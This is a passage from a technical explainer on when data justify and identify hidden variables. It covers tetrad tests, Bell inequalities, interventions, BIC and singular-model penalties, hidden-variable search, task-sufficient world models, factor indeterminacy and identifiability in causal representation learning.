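With more observables, a system can distinguish one latent from two. Silva and colleagues do this by comparing groups of three. Suppose exams 1, 2 and 3 depend on one ability and exams 4, 5 and 6 on another. All three products are equal for exams 1, 2, 3 and 4, and also for exams 1, 4, 5 and 6. If exams 1 and 4 shared a single latent parent, that parent would have to account for all six exams, and the products would also be equal for exams 1, 2, 4 and 5. They aren't, because two of those exams depend on each ability. Silva and colleagues' algorithm uses this comparison to sort observables into groups without needing the number of latents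 in advance, provided each latent has at least three clean measurements. The latents' values have to be estimated separately.

The arithmetic also depends on each score being a linear function of the ability plus noise. If the relationship is curved, covariances don't properly describe the dependence, and scores that share a single latent variable may fail the test. *A generalized tetrad constraint for testing conditional independence given a latent variable* (2025) criticises the usual methods for assuming linearity and proposes a version of the test for nonlinear models.

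### When data rule a hidden cause out

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a mathematical result showing that any ordinary probability model can be enlarged until every correlation in it has a hidden common cause. Data can therefore count against hidden causes only if those causes must meet some further condition. The clearest example of such evidence comes from experiments on pairs of quantum particles, based on an idea of the physicist John Bell.

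A source sends one particle to each of two distant stations. Each station measures its particle at one of two settings and gets +1 or −1. For each combination of settings, let E be the average product of the two results. The CHSH quantity, named after the physicists Clauser, Horne, Shimony and Holt, is

S = E(1,1) + E(1,2) + E(2,1) − E(2,2),

where the first number in each bracket is the left station's setting and the second is the right station's.

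Suppose that a hidden variable, set at the source, fixes what each particle would do at either setting. Call the left particle's two results L₁ and L₂, and the right particle's R₁ and R₂. Each pair of particles then contributes

L₁(R₁ + R₂) + L₂(R₁ − R₂)

to S. If R₁ and R₂ are equal, the second bracket is 0 and the first is +2 or −2. If they differ, the first bracket is 0 and the second is +2 or −2. Every pair therefore contributes +2 or −2, and the average can't be greater than 2. Adding local chance to the results doesn't raise this limit, as long as the hidden variable makes the two stations' results independent.

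Quantum mechanics predicts that for suitable particles and settings, three of the averages are about 0.707 and the fourth is about −0.707, so S is 2√2, or about 2.83. Experiments have found these correlations. A hidden cause could explain any one of the four averages, but no single set of hidden instructions can produce all four.

The limit of 2 rests on assumptions about the hidden variable and the experiment:

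- Locality: given the hidden variable, the setting at one station doesn't affect the result at the other. Experimenters can support this by choosing the settings so late that no signal at the speed of light could pass between the stations in time.
- No conspiracy: the hidden variable is independent of the choice of settings.
- Fair sampling: the particles that the detectors miss don't differ from the rest in a way that biases the results. Highly efficient detectors make this assumption unnecessary.

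Better equipment can't establish all of this. Experimenters can check that the overall frequencies at one station don't depend on the other station's setting, but not that this holds for each value of a variable they never see. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that the correlations are not strictly empirical evidence against Reichenbach's principle. Someone can still keep a hidden common cause by giving up locality or the independence of the settings. For most purposes that is a lot to give up, and a system that explained every correlation by an ordinary hidden cause would get these experiments wrong.

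### What interventions add

Interventions can separate explanations that fit passive records equally well, as with the forced cell in the glider example. Suppose someone made the leading lady ill on randomly chosen nights. If she infects the leading man, he would have a 42.9% chance of illness on those nights. If the restaurant is responsible, his chance would stay at 17%. In the two-room example, someone could set room one's temperature directly. Room two's temperature would follow if warm air passes between the rooms, but not if the sun warms both.

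Interventions can also reveal a hidden cause alongside a direct effect. Suppose each extra unit of X raises Y by half a unit, and a hidden variable H is added to both. If H and the remaining noise in X each have a variance of 1, then in passive records Y rises by a full unit for each unit of X, because a high X is also a sign of a high H. When someone sets X from outside, Y rises by only half a unit, and the difference between the two slopes comes from H.

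Hou and colleagues turned these comparisons into a statistical method. It requires an experiment on every observed variable, and they prove that fewer are not enough in the worst case when hidden causes and selection are both possible. The experiments need not fix a variable's value and can instead change how it responds to its causes. The method first tests which other variables shift in each experiment. It then tests whether pairs of variables remain dependent after adjusting for the variables that influence them. If a pair remains dependent and neither variable shifts the other, the method reports a hidden cause. It also reports one if an intervention changes the relationship between a variable and its effect, as in the example of the two slopes. For 20 variables, this takes at most 1,000 tests, whereas the number FCI requires can grow exponentially with the number of variables.

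The tests used simulated systems with 20 observed variables, two hidden common causes and two selection rules, with 500 samples from each experiment and 500 without intervention. With continuous data, the method reported at least one false hidden cause in 3% of 100 runs and missed at least one real one in 4%. With count data, which resemble measurements of gene activity, it gave false alarms in 2% of runs but missed 64.5% of the pairs of variables that shared a hidden cause. Without the selection rules, it made no errors of either kind on these pairs in any run.

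In the same simulations, Hou and colleagues also tested a version of their method that assumes there is no selection. On systems with two selection rules and no hidden causes, this version wrongly reported hidden causes in every run with continuous data and in 93% of runs with count data.

They then applied the full method to 51 genes in lung cancer cells, using experiments that had reduced the activity of each gene in turn. It flagged 200 of the 1,275 possible pairs. For example, reducing the activity of either TRIM22 or IFI16 did not detectably shift the other, yet the two remained strongly dependent after adjustment for the genes that influence them. Many hidden causes are plausible, since the analysis included only 51 of the about 20,000 protein-coding genes in human cells. But nobody knows the true graph, so the error rate among the 200 pairs is unknown. When they switched to a different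 statistical test, 11.5% of the original pairs dropped out, and 12.8% of the pairs on the resulting list were new.

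## When is an extra variable worth its complexity?

Hou and colleagues' method flagged 200 hidden causes among 51 genes. A model that included them all would have about four times as many latents as observables, and each latent would add parameters that can fit noise. How well a model fits its training data is therefore a poor guide to whether a latent belongs in it (relying on training error has also misled language-model agents). Statisticians compare models with and without the latent, using rules that weigh fit against complexity.

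### The price of a parameter

The marginal likelihood of a model M is the probability it gives to the data D, averaged over all values of its parameters θ and weighted by how plausible each value was beforehand:

P(D | M) = ∫ P(D | θ, M) p(θ | M) dθ.

Suppose a coin lands heads seven times in ten flips. One model treats the coin as fair, and the other gives it an unknown bias, with every value equally likely at the start. The best-fitting bias, 0.7, gives this sequence a probability of 0.0022, about twice the fair coin's 0.0010. But the second model also allows biases such as 0.1, which make the sequence very unlikely, and its average over all biases is only 0.0008, so the flips slightly favor the fair coin. With 70 heads in 100 flips, they would favor the unknown bias by 427 to 1.

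This average is hard to calculate for large models. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which Gideon Schwarz published in 1978, approximates its logarithm by

log P(D | θ̂, M) − (d/2) log n,

where θ̂ is the best-fitting set of parameters, d is the number of parameters and n is the number of samples. The penalty comes from the averaging. With n samples, the data usually narrow a parameter down to a range proportional to 1/√n, so only about that fraction of its prior fits well. With d parameters the fraction is about n^(−d/2), and its logarithm is the penalty. For 70 heads in 100 flips, the best bias improves the log-likelihood by 8.2 and costs 2.3, which gives odds of about 370 to 1. (These are natural logarithms, whose unit is the nat, or 1.44 bits.)

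Minimum description length (MDL) reaches a similar rule through data compression. A sender first states the parameters and then encodes the data with their help. A hundred flips take 100 bits if the code assumes a fair coin. If it assumes a bias of 0.7, they take 88 bits, plus 3.3 bits to state the bias to a precision of about 1/√n. The total is shorter, so the parameter is worth having. *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* calls such two-part codes crude and recommends refined versions, which use a single universal code for each model. (Condensation, a theory of how to organise latents, counts the cost of retrieving information instead.)

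### One latent against a table

A model with one binary latent variable behind k binary observables has 2k + 1 parameters, while the full table has 2^k − 1, counted as in the phosphorus example, where k was 6. At 1,000 samples, the BIC penalty is 3.45 nats per parameter.

| Observables | Latent model | Full table | Latent's advantage in penalty (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 3 | −6.9 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
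| 4 | 9 | 15 | 20.7 |
| 5 | 11 | 31 | 69.1 |
| 6 | 13 | 63 | 172.7 |

The table always fits at least as well as the latent model, but with six observables and 1,000 samples it must fit better by 173 nats to get the higher score. If the observables are independent given the latent, the table's 50 extra parameters fit only noise, which improves its fit by about 25 nats on average. If they are not, the table's advantage grows in proportion to the number of samples, while the penalty grows only with the logarithm of that number. An advantage of 0.05 nats per sample is 50 nats at 1,000 samples, so the latent model still scores higher. At 10,000 samples the advantage is 500 nats and the penalty difference is 230, so the table scores higher.

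With only two glider sensors, a latent variable doesn't reduce the number of parameters. The scientists do need to record the correlation between the sensors, because doing so improves the fit by about 37 nats over 100,000 timesteps and adds a complexity penalty of 5.8 nats. But a joint probability table records it with three parameters, while a general glider model has five. The toy glider model had only two because it assumed that gliders always trigger both sensors and that stray firings are equally common at each. A table that assumes equal firing rates at the two sensors also has two parameters.

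A latent-variable model has to beat the best observation-only model anyone can find, which may be much smaller than the full table and harder to beat. For six observables, a chain in which each depends directly only on the one before has 11 parameters, two fewer than the latent model. A model with one parameter for each observable and one for each pair has 21. If a single, imperfectly visible cause is behind all six observables, the chain will fit worse once there is enough data, but it may still score better when there are few samples.

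### When parameters become redundant

BIC's penalty assumes that the data narrow down every parameter, but with latents they often don't. Suppose a latent is on in a fraction a of samples and raises a sensor reading by b when it is on. If either a or b is 0, the other can take any value without affecting the data. When the latent is weak, the data determine little more than the product ab. Suppose a and b both lie between 0 and 1, and 10,000 samples can rule out any product above 0.01. The remaining values cover 5.6% of the possible combinations, whereas they would cover only 0.01% if the data had narrowed each parameter separately to a range of 0.01. The average likelihood is therefore hundreds of times higher than BIC would suggest by counting two parameters.

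Statisticians call such models singular. In *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*, Watanabe (2012) notes that models with hidden variables are generally singular, and replaces the penalty (d/2) log n with λ log n. λ, called the learning coefficient or real log canonical threshold, measures how quickly the share of the prior that fits well shrinks as data accumulate. It equals d/2 in an ordinary model, but in a singular model with a smooth, positive prior it can be smaller, and it depends on the true distribution.

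Rusakov and Geiger (2013), in *Asymptotic Model Selection for Naive Bayesian Networks*, calculated this coefficient for the latent model in the table above. For three or more observables, it is (2k + 1)/2, the value BIC assumes, if at least three of them depend on the latent. It falls to (2k − 1)/2 if only two do, and to (k + 1)/2 if all the observables are independent.

Suppose six observables are independent, and compare the latent model with a six-parameter model that treats them as independent. At 1,000 samples, BIC penalizes the latent model by 24.2 nats more, or odds of about 30 billion to 1 against it. The correct extra penalty is 3.5 nats, or about 30 to 1, apart from a factor that doesn't grow with the number of samples. With two observables, the latent model's coefficient is 3/2, the same as the full table's. The glider model therefore roughly ties with the table instead of losing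 to it, because two sensors can determine at most three of its five parameters.

Drton and Plummer (2013), in *A Bayesian information criterion for singular models*, tested Watanabe's theory on a mixture of two bell curves, a model with three parameters. BIC implies that twice the log marginal likelihood, measured against the true distribution, should fall by 3 for each unit of log n. In simulations it fell by 2.98 when the data came from two curves, but by only 1.62 when they came from one, where Watanabe's theory predicts 1.5.

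λ depends on the distribution the system is trying to learn, so the system can't look it up. Drton and Plummer instead average the penalties that would apply if each smaller model were true, weighted by how well those models explain the data. They tested this on ten responses that depended on 15 inputs through five intermediate quantities. With 300 samples, selecting by BIC gave only three or four intermediate quantities in virtually every run, while the new criterion gave all five in the vast majority. With 1,000 samples, both gave five in nearly every run.

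Watanabe's criterion, WBIC, averages the model's log loss over parameters drawn from a modified posterior, in which each data point has 1/log n of its usual weight. This gives the right penalty without the need to calculate λ, but drawing the parameters takes much more computation than BIC. Variational methods take less computation than WBIC, but according to *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics* (2022), the log n term in their estimate of the marginal likelihood differs from the true one in singular models.

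BIC's error matters most when data are limited. *Consistency of the Bayesian Information Criterion for Model Selection* (2026) proves that, under explicit conditions, BIC still converges on the right number of latents in factor analysis as the sample grows. Factor analysis is the kind of model used to explain the exam scores.

A milder penalty also doesn't always favour adding a latent variable. Zhou, Ng and Zhang (2026), in *Differentiable Causal Discovery for Singular Linear Models under Confounding*, simulated five variables with several hidden common causes. At one singular setting, BIC gave a better score to a graph that left out one of those causes, while WBIC scored the two graphs almost equally. Both graphs imply exactly the same distribution at that setting, so no passive data could support including the extra cause. Zhou and colleagues count the result against BIC, and WBIC's near-tie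 does reflect the evidence better, but it still gives a system no reason to add the variable.

### Where candidates come from

These scores apply only to models already proposed. One way to find candidates is to look for the many extra links that appear among observed variables when a model omits a hidden one. Suppose three observed causes influence three observed effects only through a hidden variable, and each of the seven variables has two values. A network that includes the hidden variable has six arrows and 17 parameters. Without it, the effects depend on all three causes and on one another, and the network has 12 arrows and 59 parameters.

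*Discovering Hidden Variables*, by Elidan, Lotner and colleagues, describes a program that searches for places to add a hidden variable. The program learns a network over the observables and looks for groups of three variables that are all linked to one another. It enlarges each group as long as every member is linked to at least half of the group. It then replaces the links inside the group with arrows from a new hidden variable, adjusts the nearby structure, and keeps the variable if the network's score improves.

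On 1,516 days of prices for 20 technology stocks, Elidan and colleagues' program proposed a hidden variable behind Microsoft, Intel, Dell, Cisco and Yahoo, which appeared to distinguish days when the market was strong from days when it was flat. They also tested the program by hiding variables from networks they already knew. In 12 of 13 cases, the network it found scored better than the true structure, although the true structure predicted new data significantly better. A good score is therefore weak evidence that a system has found the right hidden variable. For one class of models, Dong, Ng and colleagues (2025) show in *Score-based Greedy Search for Structure Identification of Partially Observed Causal Models* that, with enough data, the best score identifies the true structure, including its hidden variables, except for differences that don't change the independences.

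Another approach is to allow an unlimited number of latents but make each new one improbable. In the Chinese restaurant process, a system sorts items into hidden kinds one at a time. After n items, the next belongs to a given existing kind with probability proportional to that kind's size, and to a new kind with probability α/(n + α). If α is 1, the 1,001st item has a 1 in 1,001 chance of starting a new kind before the system examines it, though the system can still assign it to a new kind if it is unlike all the others. On average, this prior gives about 7.5 kinds among 1,000 items. The Indian buffet process is a similar prior for items that can have several hidden features at once. Someone still has to choose α, and if it stays fixed, the system may keep reporting small, spurious kinds even as it receives more data.

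Inductive logic programming, which learns logical rules from examples and background facts, has its own version of this problem, called predicate invention. *Inductive logic programming at 30* (2020) uses the example of learning "grandparent" from "mother" and "father". Without a new predicate, a program needs four rules, one for each combination of mothers and fathers. If it invents a predicate that means "parent", it needs three: a mother is a parent, a father is a parent, and a parent's parent is a grandparent. Defining "great-grandparent" takes eight rules without "parent" and three with it. "Parent" has a definition in terms of the original predicates, so a system could eliminate it, as with specific gravity, but the program would be longer.

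It is less clear when a program should invent a predicate. *Theory reconstruction* (2016) reports that methods that create predicates from the similarities or differences between formulas tend to produce many useless ones. Cropper and Morel (2021), in *Predicate Invention by Learning From Failures*, make this choice part of the search for a program. When a candidate program fails, their system infers which other programs must also fail and excludes them. It also excludes redundant programs, and they prove that this never removes the best solutions.

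The Apperception Engine, from *Making sense of sensory input* (2019), applies a similar search to streams of sensor readings. It looks for a short theory, made up of objects, properties and causal laws, that reproduces the readings. The theory may include objects and properties that no sensor records. It must also satisfy "unity conditions", which require its parts to form a connected whole and so rule out a mere list of the readings. The engine predicted future readings and filled in missing ones significantly better than neural networks did for cellular automata, simple tunes, intelligence-test sequences and scenes in which one object hides another. Its search over symbolic theories is practical only for small problems like these.

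### Adding only what the task requires

All these methods judge a latent by how well it helps explain the observations. A system that acts could use a narrower rule and keep only the variables that matter for its task. *Learning Task-Sufficient World Models by Synergizing Agentic Exploration and Structured Modeling* (Feng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) defines these as the variables the reward directly depends on, together with those that directly influence them one step earlier. Given these variables and the action, the rest of the state provides no further information about the reward.

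MIST-WM starts with a latent state of 256 or 512 numbers and adds 32 more for each new task, regardless of how many the task requires. It then learns a mask, a weight between 0 and 1 for each number, to remove the unnecessary ones. Training favours masks that preserve information about which task the system is doing and the ability to predict reward, and penalises the total weight. The policy, which chooses actions, receives only the masked state.

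The system also learns to probe its surroundings. It favours behaviours that produce clearly different observations for different values of a hidden factor, such as lifting two cubes of different weights.

MIST-WM had the highest success rate of five methods on seven of eight simulated robot tasks. It closed a box in 94% of attempts, compared with 26% for Dreamer-v3, the world model it builds on. In these tests, the models were trained on one task at a time, so the results show the benefit of probing and pruning but provide little evidence about expansion. In tests on new tasks, removing the mask hurt performance more than removing the other parts of the training objective. None of the comparisons tested the model without expansion.

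### What a task-sufficient state leaves out

Suppose a cleaning robot earns reward for removing dirt, and its tank may contain either of two solvents. They clean equally well, but one gives off harmful fumes. A minimal state for this task won't distinguish between them. If the robot's overseers later want to penalise the fumes, no policy or monitor that reads only this state can identify the solvent in the tank.

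Feng and colleagues' results include a similar omission. In a simulated cube-stacking task, they trained small networks to read physical quantities from the latent state. The table gives the R² of these readouts, where 1 is perfect. The middle column is for a version that explored at random. DINO-WM is a world model built on a general-purpose vision network.

| Quantity | MIST-WM | Random exploration | DINO-WM |
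|---|---|---|---|
| Cube position | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| Cube orientation | 0.94 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| Cube mass | 0.96 | 0.03 | 0.61 |
| Object size | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.76 |

MIST-WM's state contained almost no information about size, which a robot would need if it later had to avoid wedging an object into a gap. It did contain information about mass, but the researchers had built scenes with cubes of different weights so that the system could discover it, and nobody can design such scenes for a hazard they haven't thought of. DINO-WM kept size but lost most of the information about orientation, so a general-purpose representation isn't a reliable safeguard either.

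An expandable state could include the solvent once fumes become part of the task, but by then the robot may already have released some fumes. The definition also goes back only one step from the reward, so it can exclude a slow cause that affects the reward through several steps.

Kim (2026) argues in *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* that a latent state should keep only what its function requires. Kim accepts that states shaped by reward may lose information needed for other tasks. An exact belief state, which gives the probability of every hidden state, would be enough for any reward that depends on those states, provided the system also knows how the environment works. But in realistic environments, it is far too large to compute. It takes less computation to have the system predict known hazards from the start, whether or not they affect its reward,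 and store raw sensor records so that it can learn about other hazards later.

BIC and the marginal likelihood don't depend on reward, so they could favour including a variable for the solvent if it helped to predict any sensor reading. But they score a variable by how much it improves predictions overall, which gives little weight to rare events. Suppose a hidden fault causes an accident about once in a million timesteps, and a model that includes the fault assigns the accident 100 times the probability that a model without it does. One accident then improves the fit by at most 4.6 nats, while BIC's penalty for one extra parameter is 6.9 nats after a million timesteps. By this standard the fault isn't yet worth including, however much harm the accident did.

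## How much about a hidden variable can data determine?

A latent can earn its place in a model by improving predictions and still have properties that no amount of data would settle. The readings of glider sensors A and B fit many different numbers of gliders passing A, because some gliders may hit debris on the way. But they do settle how many gliders pass A and go on to reach B. If those gliders always trigger both sensors, and every other firing at B is independent of A, their rate is

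(p_AB − p_A p_B) / (1 − p_A − p_B + p_AB),

where p_A and p_B are how often each sensor fires and p_AB is how often B fires 100 steps after A. For the scientists' figures this is the toy model's 0.0099%, whatever happens to the gliders that never arrive.

Identifiability is the property that unlimited data of a given kind would fix some feature of a model. Ni defines it relative to a class of models and a target, which is the feature someone wants to know. Data identify the target if every model in the class that gives the true distribution of observables also gives the same value for the target. In symbols,

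{τ(M) : M in the class, P_M = P_M₀} = {τ(M₀)},

where M₀ is the true model, P_M is the distribution of observables under model M, and τ(M) is the target. More data give a better estimate of the distribution but can't separate two models that share it. A narrower class can. In the original toy model every glider that passes A reaches B, so the data also identify the number passing A, but only because that model excludes the alternative in advance.

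### Grades of ambiguity

Data rarely determine latent variables exactly. Reizinger, Balestriero and colleagues (2025) give colour as an example in *Position*, a paper on the theory of self-supervised learning (training without labels). A program could describe the colours in a photo by red, green and blue components or by hue, saturation and brightness, and the photo would look the same. Researchers therefore prove that data identify latent variables "up to" some change. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) recommends stating that change for a particular component and use.

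Suppose a robot's camera images depend on three latents: the position h of its hand, the position c of a cup that the hand pushes, and the brightness b of the room. The ambiguities run roughly from mild to severe:

| Remaining ambiguity | What the robot might learn |
|---|---|
| Relabelling | h, c and b in an unknown order |
| Rescaling | −2c or c³ in place of c |
| Mixing with causal parents | c + h² in place of c, with h and b separate |
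| Mixing within blocks | Two mixtures of h and c, with b separate |
| Arbitrary mixing | Three numbers that each depend on h, c and b |

In the first two rows, each learned variable still corresponds to one quantity in the world. Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning*, call this component-wise identifiability and describe the block version as weaker but often more realistic. In a milder form of the last row, the mixing is linear, so a linear readout trained on labelled examples could recover each quantity even though no single learned variable corresponds to any of them.

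These ambiguities matter when someone wants to change or monitor one thing at a time, though they need not affect prediction. *DSReg* (Zheng, Klindt and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a household robot that must slide a cup to the left without moving a nearby knife. If one learned variable mixes the two positions, a correction meant for the cup can also shift the knife.

### Rotating two factors

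The classic example of linear mixing comes from factor analysis. Suppose exam scores depend on two independent abilities, verbal (V) and numerical (N), and each ability follows a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, with mean 0 and variance 1. Now define two other variables:

U = (V + N)/√2 and W = (V − N)/√2.

U measures all-round ability and W measures a leaning towards words. The loadings of four exams on each pair are:

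| Exam | V | N | U | W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literature | 0.8 | 0 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| History | 0.8 | 0 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Algebra | 0 | 0.8 | 0.57 | −0.57 |
| Geometry | 0 | 0.8 | 0.57 | −0.57 |

The correlation between two exams is the sum of the products of their loadings on each variable. Literature and history have a correlation of 0.64 with either V and N or U and W (for U and W, 0.32 + 0.32), and literature and algebra have a correlation of 0 with either pair (for U and W, 0.32 − 0.32). U and W also have variance 1, and their covariance is (1 − 1)/2 = 0, which for jointly Gaussian variables means that they are independent. They therefore satisfy every assumption that V and N did.

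Turning the axes by any other angle works too, because the joint density of V and N is proportional to exp(−(v² + n²)/2), which depends only on the distance from the centre. If one psychologist believed in verbal and numerical ability, and another in all-round ability and a leaning towards verbal or numerical, no number of exam results of this kind could show which of them was right.

This problem doesn't arise when the factors are non-Gaussian. Suppose V and N are each +1 or −1 with equal probability. When they agree, U is √2 or −√2 and W is 0. When they differ, U is 0 and W is √2 or −√2. U and W are still uncorrelated but no longer independent, because one of them is 0 exactly when the other isn't. The only rotations that produce independent variables are those that give back V and N, possibly swapped or with their signs reversed.

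The general result is the Darmois–Skitovich theorem. As Ni states it, if two weighted sums of independent variables are independent of each other, every variable with a nonzero weight in both sums must be Gaussian. Independent component analysis uses this theorem to recover non-Gaussian factors from linear mixtures, up to order and scale. The scale cannot be determined because doubling a factor and halving its loadings leaves the mixtures unchanged. Ni warns that noise close to Gaussian may provide little information in a finite sample, even when the theorem applies.

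### Exact loadings, uncertain factor

Someone could know every loading exactly and still not know what the factor is. The psychologist Charles Spearman explained test scores with a general intelligence factor, g. In a review of Spearman's 1927 book, Edwin Wilson pointed out that several different variables could serve as g. *Perspectives on Latent Factor Indeterminacy and its Implications for Data Representation* (Peeters, 2026) sets out the argument and its history.

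Take a factor with variance 1 and split it into two parts. One is the best linear prediction of the factor from the exam scores. Its variance is R², the share of the factor's variance that the scores account for. The other is the remainder, which has variance 1 − R² and is uncorrelated with every score. Now reverse the sign of the remainder. The result is a different variable with the same variance and the same loadings, so it fits the model equally well. The correlation between the two versions is

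R² − (1 − R²) = 2R² − 1.

This is Louis Guttman's index, the lowest correlation that two valid versions of the factor can have. For one ability with loadings of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 on four exams, R² is 0.88, so any two versions have a correlation of at least 0.77. With weaker exams the index falls quickly. If each exam has a loading of 0.447, every two exams have a correlation of 0.2, and the results are:

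| Number of exams | R² | Lowest correlation between versions |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| 12 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 36 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 396 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

With four such exams, two equally valid versions of the ability can be uncorrelated, in which case knowing a student's position on one would not help us predict their position on the other.

Statisticians disagree about how serious this is. In the 1980s, David Bartholomew argued that it is only ordinary uncertainty, because each student has a definite ability and the scores give a probability distribution over it. Michael Maraun replied in 1996 that many distinct variables satisfy the model, and Peeters also thinks that a probability distribution doesn't solve the problem. All these variables give the same predictions for these exams. But someone might use the ability to predict job performance, which could depend on the part of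 the ability that the exams miss. The loadings provide no information about that part.

More observables help determine a hidden factor. In the 1930s, Piaggio showed that the indeterminate part of the factor vanishes as the number of tests grows without limit. Peeters concludes that factor analysis may suit data with thousands of features better than the short questionnaires psychologists use it on. This favours AI systems with many sensors, provided the sensors share the factor and have independent errors.

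### Three views of a discrete variable

Some hidden variables have only a few possible values, such as present and absent. Let π be how often such a latent is present, and let dᵢ be how much its presence raises the chance that sensor i fires. If the sensors are independent given the latent, the covariance of sensors i and j is

Cᵢⱼ = π(1 − π) dᵢ dⱼ.

Two sensors give only one covariance, and a rare latent with strong effects can produce the same value as a common latent with weak ones. A third sensor adds two more covariances and a triple product T, the average product of all three sensors' deviations from their means:

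T = π(1 − π)(1 − 2π) d₁d₂d₃.

The unknown effects cancel in the ratio

T² / (C₁₂C₁₃C₂₃) = (1 − 2π)² / (π(1 − π)).

If the ratio is 2.25, π must be 0.2 or 0.8. The two values describe the same model with "present" and "absent" swapped. The covariances then give the size of each effect, as long as all three sensors respond to the latent variable.

Joseph Kruskal proved a general version in 1977, and Allman, Matias and Rhodes, in *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables* (2008), apply it to models with discrete latents. Suppose the latent has r values and three observables are independent given it. Each observable then has r distributions, one for each hidden value. Its Kruskal rank k is the largest number such that any k of those distributions are linearly independent. Data identify the model's parameters up to relabelling if

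k₁ + k₂ + k₃ ≥ 2r + 2.

A sensor with two readings has a rank of at most 2, so three of them can satisfy Kruskal's condition for a latent with two values (6 ≥ 6) but not for one with three. Treating six such sensors as three pairs raises the maximum rank of each view to 4, enough for a latent with up to five values. Two views are never enough for a latent with two or more values without further assumptions. *Bayesian Pyramids* (2021) uses Kruskal's theorem to identify models with several layers of discrete latents.

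The theorem assumes that the three views are independent given the latent variable. With three two-valued sensors, the latent model has as many parameters as the full joint probability table, so the data provide almost no way to check that assumption.

### Why nonlinear mixing is harder

A camera image depends nonlinearly on the positions and colours of the objects in view. If observables can depend on latents through any smooth, invertible function, the data may not determine the latents, even if they are non-Gaussian.

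*When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) uses a spiral to show that different latents can produce the same images. The example treats two independent Gaussian latents as a point in a plane, and rotates each point about the centre by an angle proportional to its distance from the centre. A point at distance 0.5 turns by 90° and a point at distance 1 turns by 180°. Each ring of points maps onto itself, so the overall distribution stays the same and the new coordinates are again independent Gaussians. But each new coordinate is a curved mixture of both old ones. If one process turns the old latents into images, a second process could start from the new latents, unwind the spiral and then apply the first process, producing exactly the same images.

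This can also happen with non-Gaussian latents. One can stretch or squeeze each axis until its distribution is Gaussian, apply the spiral, and then undo the stretching. This gives a new pair of independent latents with the original non-Gaussian distributions, and the mixing function can change to compensate. This doesn't work if the mixing must be linear, because a linear function can't compensate for these changes.

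Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen proved in 1999 that when hidden variables are mixed nonlinearly, assuming they are independent isn't enough to identify them. In 2019, Francesco Locatello and colleagues likewise concluded that, without further assumptions, no machine learning method can reliably learn one variable per underlying factor from unlabelled data. Later work has mostly looked for assumptions that make it possible to recover the hidden variables.

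### What restores identifiability

Each remedy adds information that the wrong latents would fail to match. The two Gaussian abilities show how this works in the linear case.

Suppose a second school has the same exams, but verbal ability there has a variance of 4. V and N are still independent, but U and W now have a covariance of (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5 and a correlation of 0.6. If a system requires its factors to be independent in both schools, it must choose V and N. The school's name is an auxiliary variable, a record of something that changes the distribution of the latents without changing how they produce the observables. A person's identity can also be an auxiliary variable. *Identifying Latent Actions and Dynamics from Offline Data via Demonstrator Diversity* (2026) proves that recordings of several demonstrators with sufficiently different habits can identify the hidden actions behind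 what they show, up to a single relabelling.

Measurements over time can also distinguish V and N from their rotation, U and W. If V has a correlation of 0.9 from one year to the next and N has a correlation of 0.5, this year's U and next year's W have a covariance of (0.9 − 0.5)/2 = 0.2, while this year's V and next year's N have a covariance of 0. If both abilities were equally persistent, both covariances would be 0 and the data would not reveal the rotation. Time structure also cannot help at scales shorter than the interval between readings, as Ren, Wang and Huang (2026) note in *Causal Representation Meets Stochastic Modeling under Generic Geometry* for events that occur in continuous time.

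Sparsity is a preference for latents that each affect few observables. Each exam has a nonzero loading on only one of V and N, but on both U and W, so sparsity favours V and N. This is weaker evidence than data from a second school, because both pairs fit the exam results equally well. If all-round ability did affect every exam, a system that preferred sparsity would choose the wrong pair.

Interventions on latents are the most direct remedy. A course that improves only verbal ability shifts both U and W, so a system that assumes each course changes only one ability would choose V. Causal representation learning is the study of latents that cause one another and how to recover them from data such as images. Many of its theorems use interventions, and *Concept Modulation Models* (2026) lists results that allow for interventions with unknown targets or several targets at once.

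The kind of intervention affects what remains ambiguous. A soft intervention changes how a latent responds to its causes without cutting it off from them. In *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* (2025), Ng, Xie and colleagues use data from several environments, with soft interventions on unknown latents. They assume that each latent is a function of its causes plus Gaussian noise, and that these relationships vary enough between environments. When the observed variables are a nonlinear mixture of the latents, they can then recover the whole causal graph, but their estimate of a latent may still be mixed with some of its direct causes.

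For example, suppose the robot learns c + h² in place of the cup's position, c. The hand, h, affects the cup's position in each environment, and adding h² gives a different effect of the same kind. Placing the cup at random, regardless of the hand, would expose the error, because c would then be independent of h but c + h² would not. The ambiguity also disappears if the cup affects something that the hand doesn't directly affect, such as a wet patch on the table. If the robot used c + h², the patch would seem to depend on the hand as well, which adds an arrow that the true graph doesn't have.

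These theorems can require many environments. Ng and colleagues' formula gives at least 18 when there are three latent variables and two of them cause the third. Each of the two causes can then be recovered separately, but the third variable remains mixed with both.

Recovering a block of latents together can take much less variation in the data than recovering each one. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) studies reward models, which score AI answers as human raters would but often favour long ones. It proves that as few as two values of length can identify the block of latents independent of length, without separating the individual latents that affect it, if the distribution of those other latents changes enough with length. An earlier approach that first recovered each length-related latent needed at least 2n + 1 values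 for n of them. However, the block excludes anything connected with length, so if careful answers tend to be longer, the reward model may also fail to reward care.

A single theorem can also give different guarantees for different latents. In *What Makes a Representation Good for Single-Cell Perturbation Prediction?* (2026), latents that vary sufficiently across experimental conditions are individually identifiable up to order and scale, while the rest are identifiable only as a linearly mixed block. A hazard that never varied in the training data would be identifiable only as part of that block, if at all.

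### Three theorems from 2026

Klindt and colleagues proved a result for LeJEPA, a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). LeJEPA trains a neural network to represent successive observations similarly, without reconstructing them. It also pushes the representations towards a Gaussian distribution to stop the network from giving every observation the same representation.

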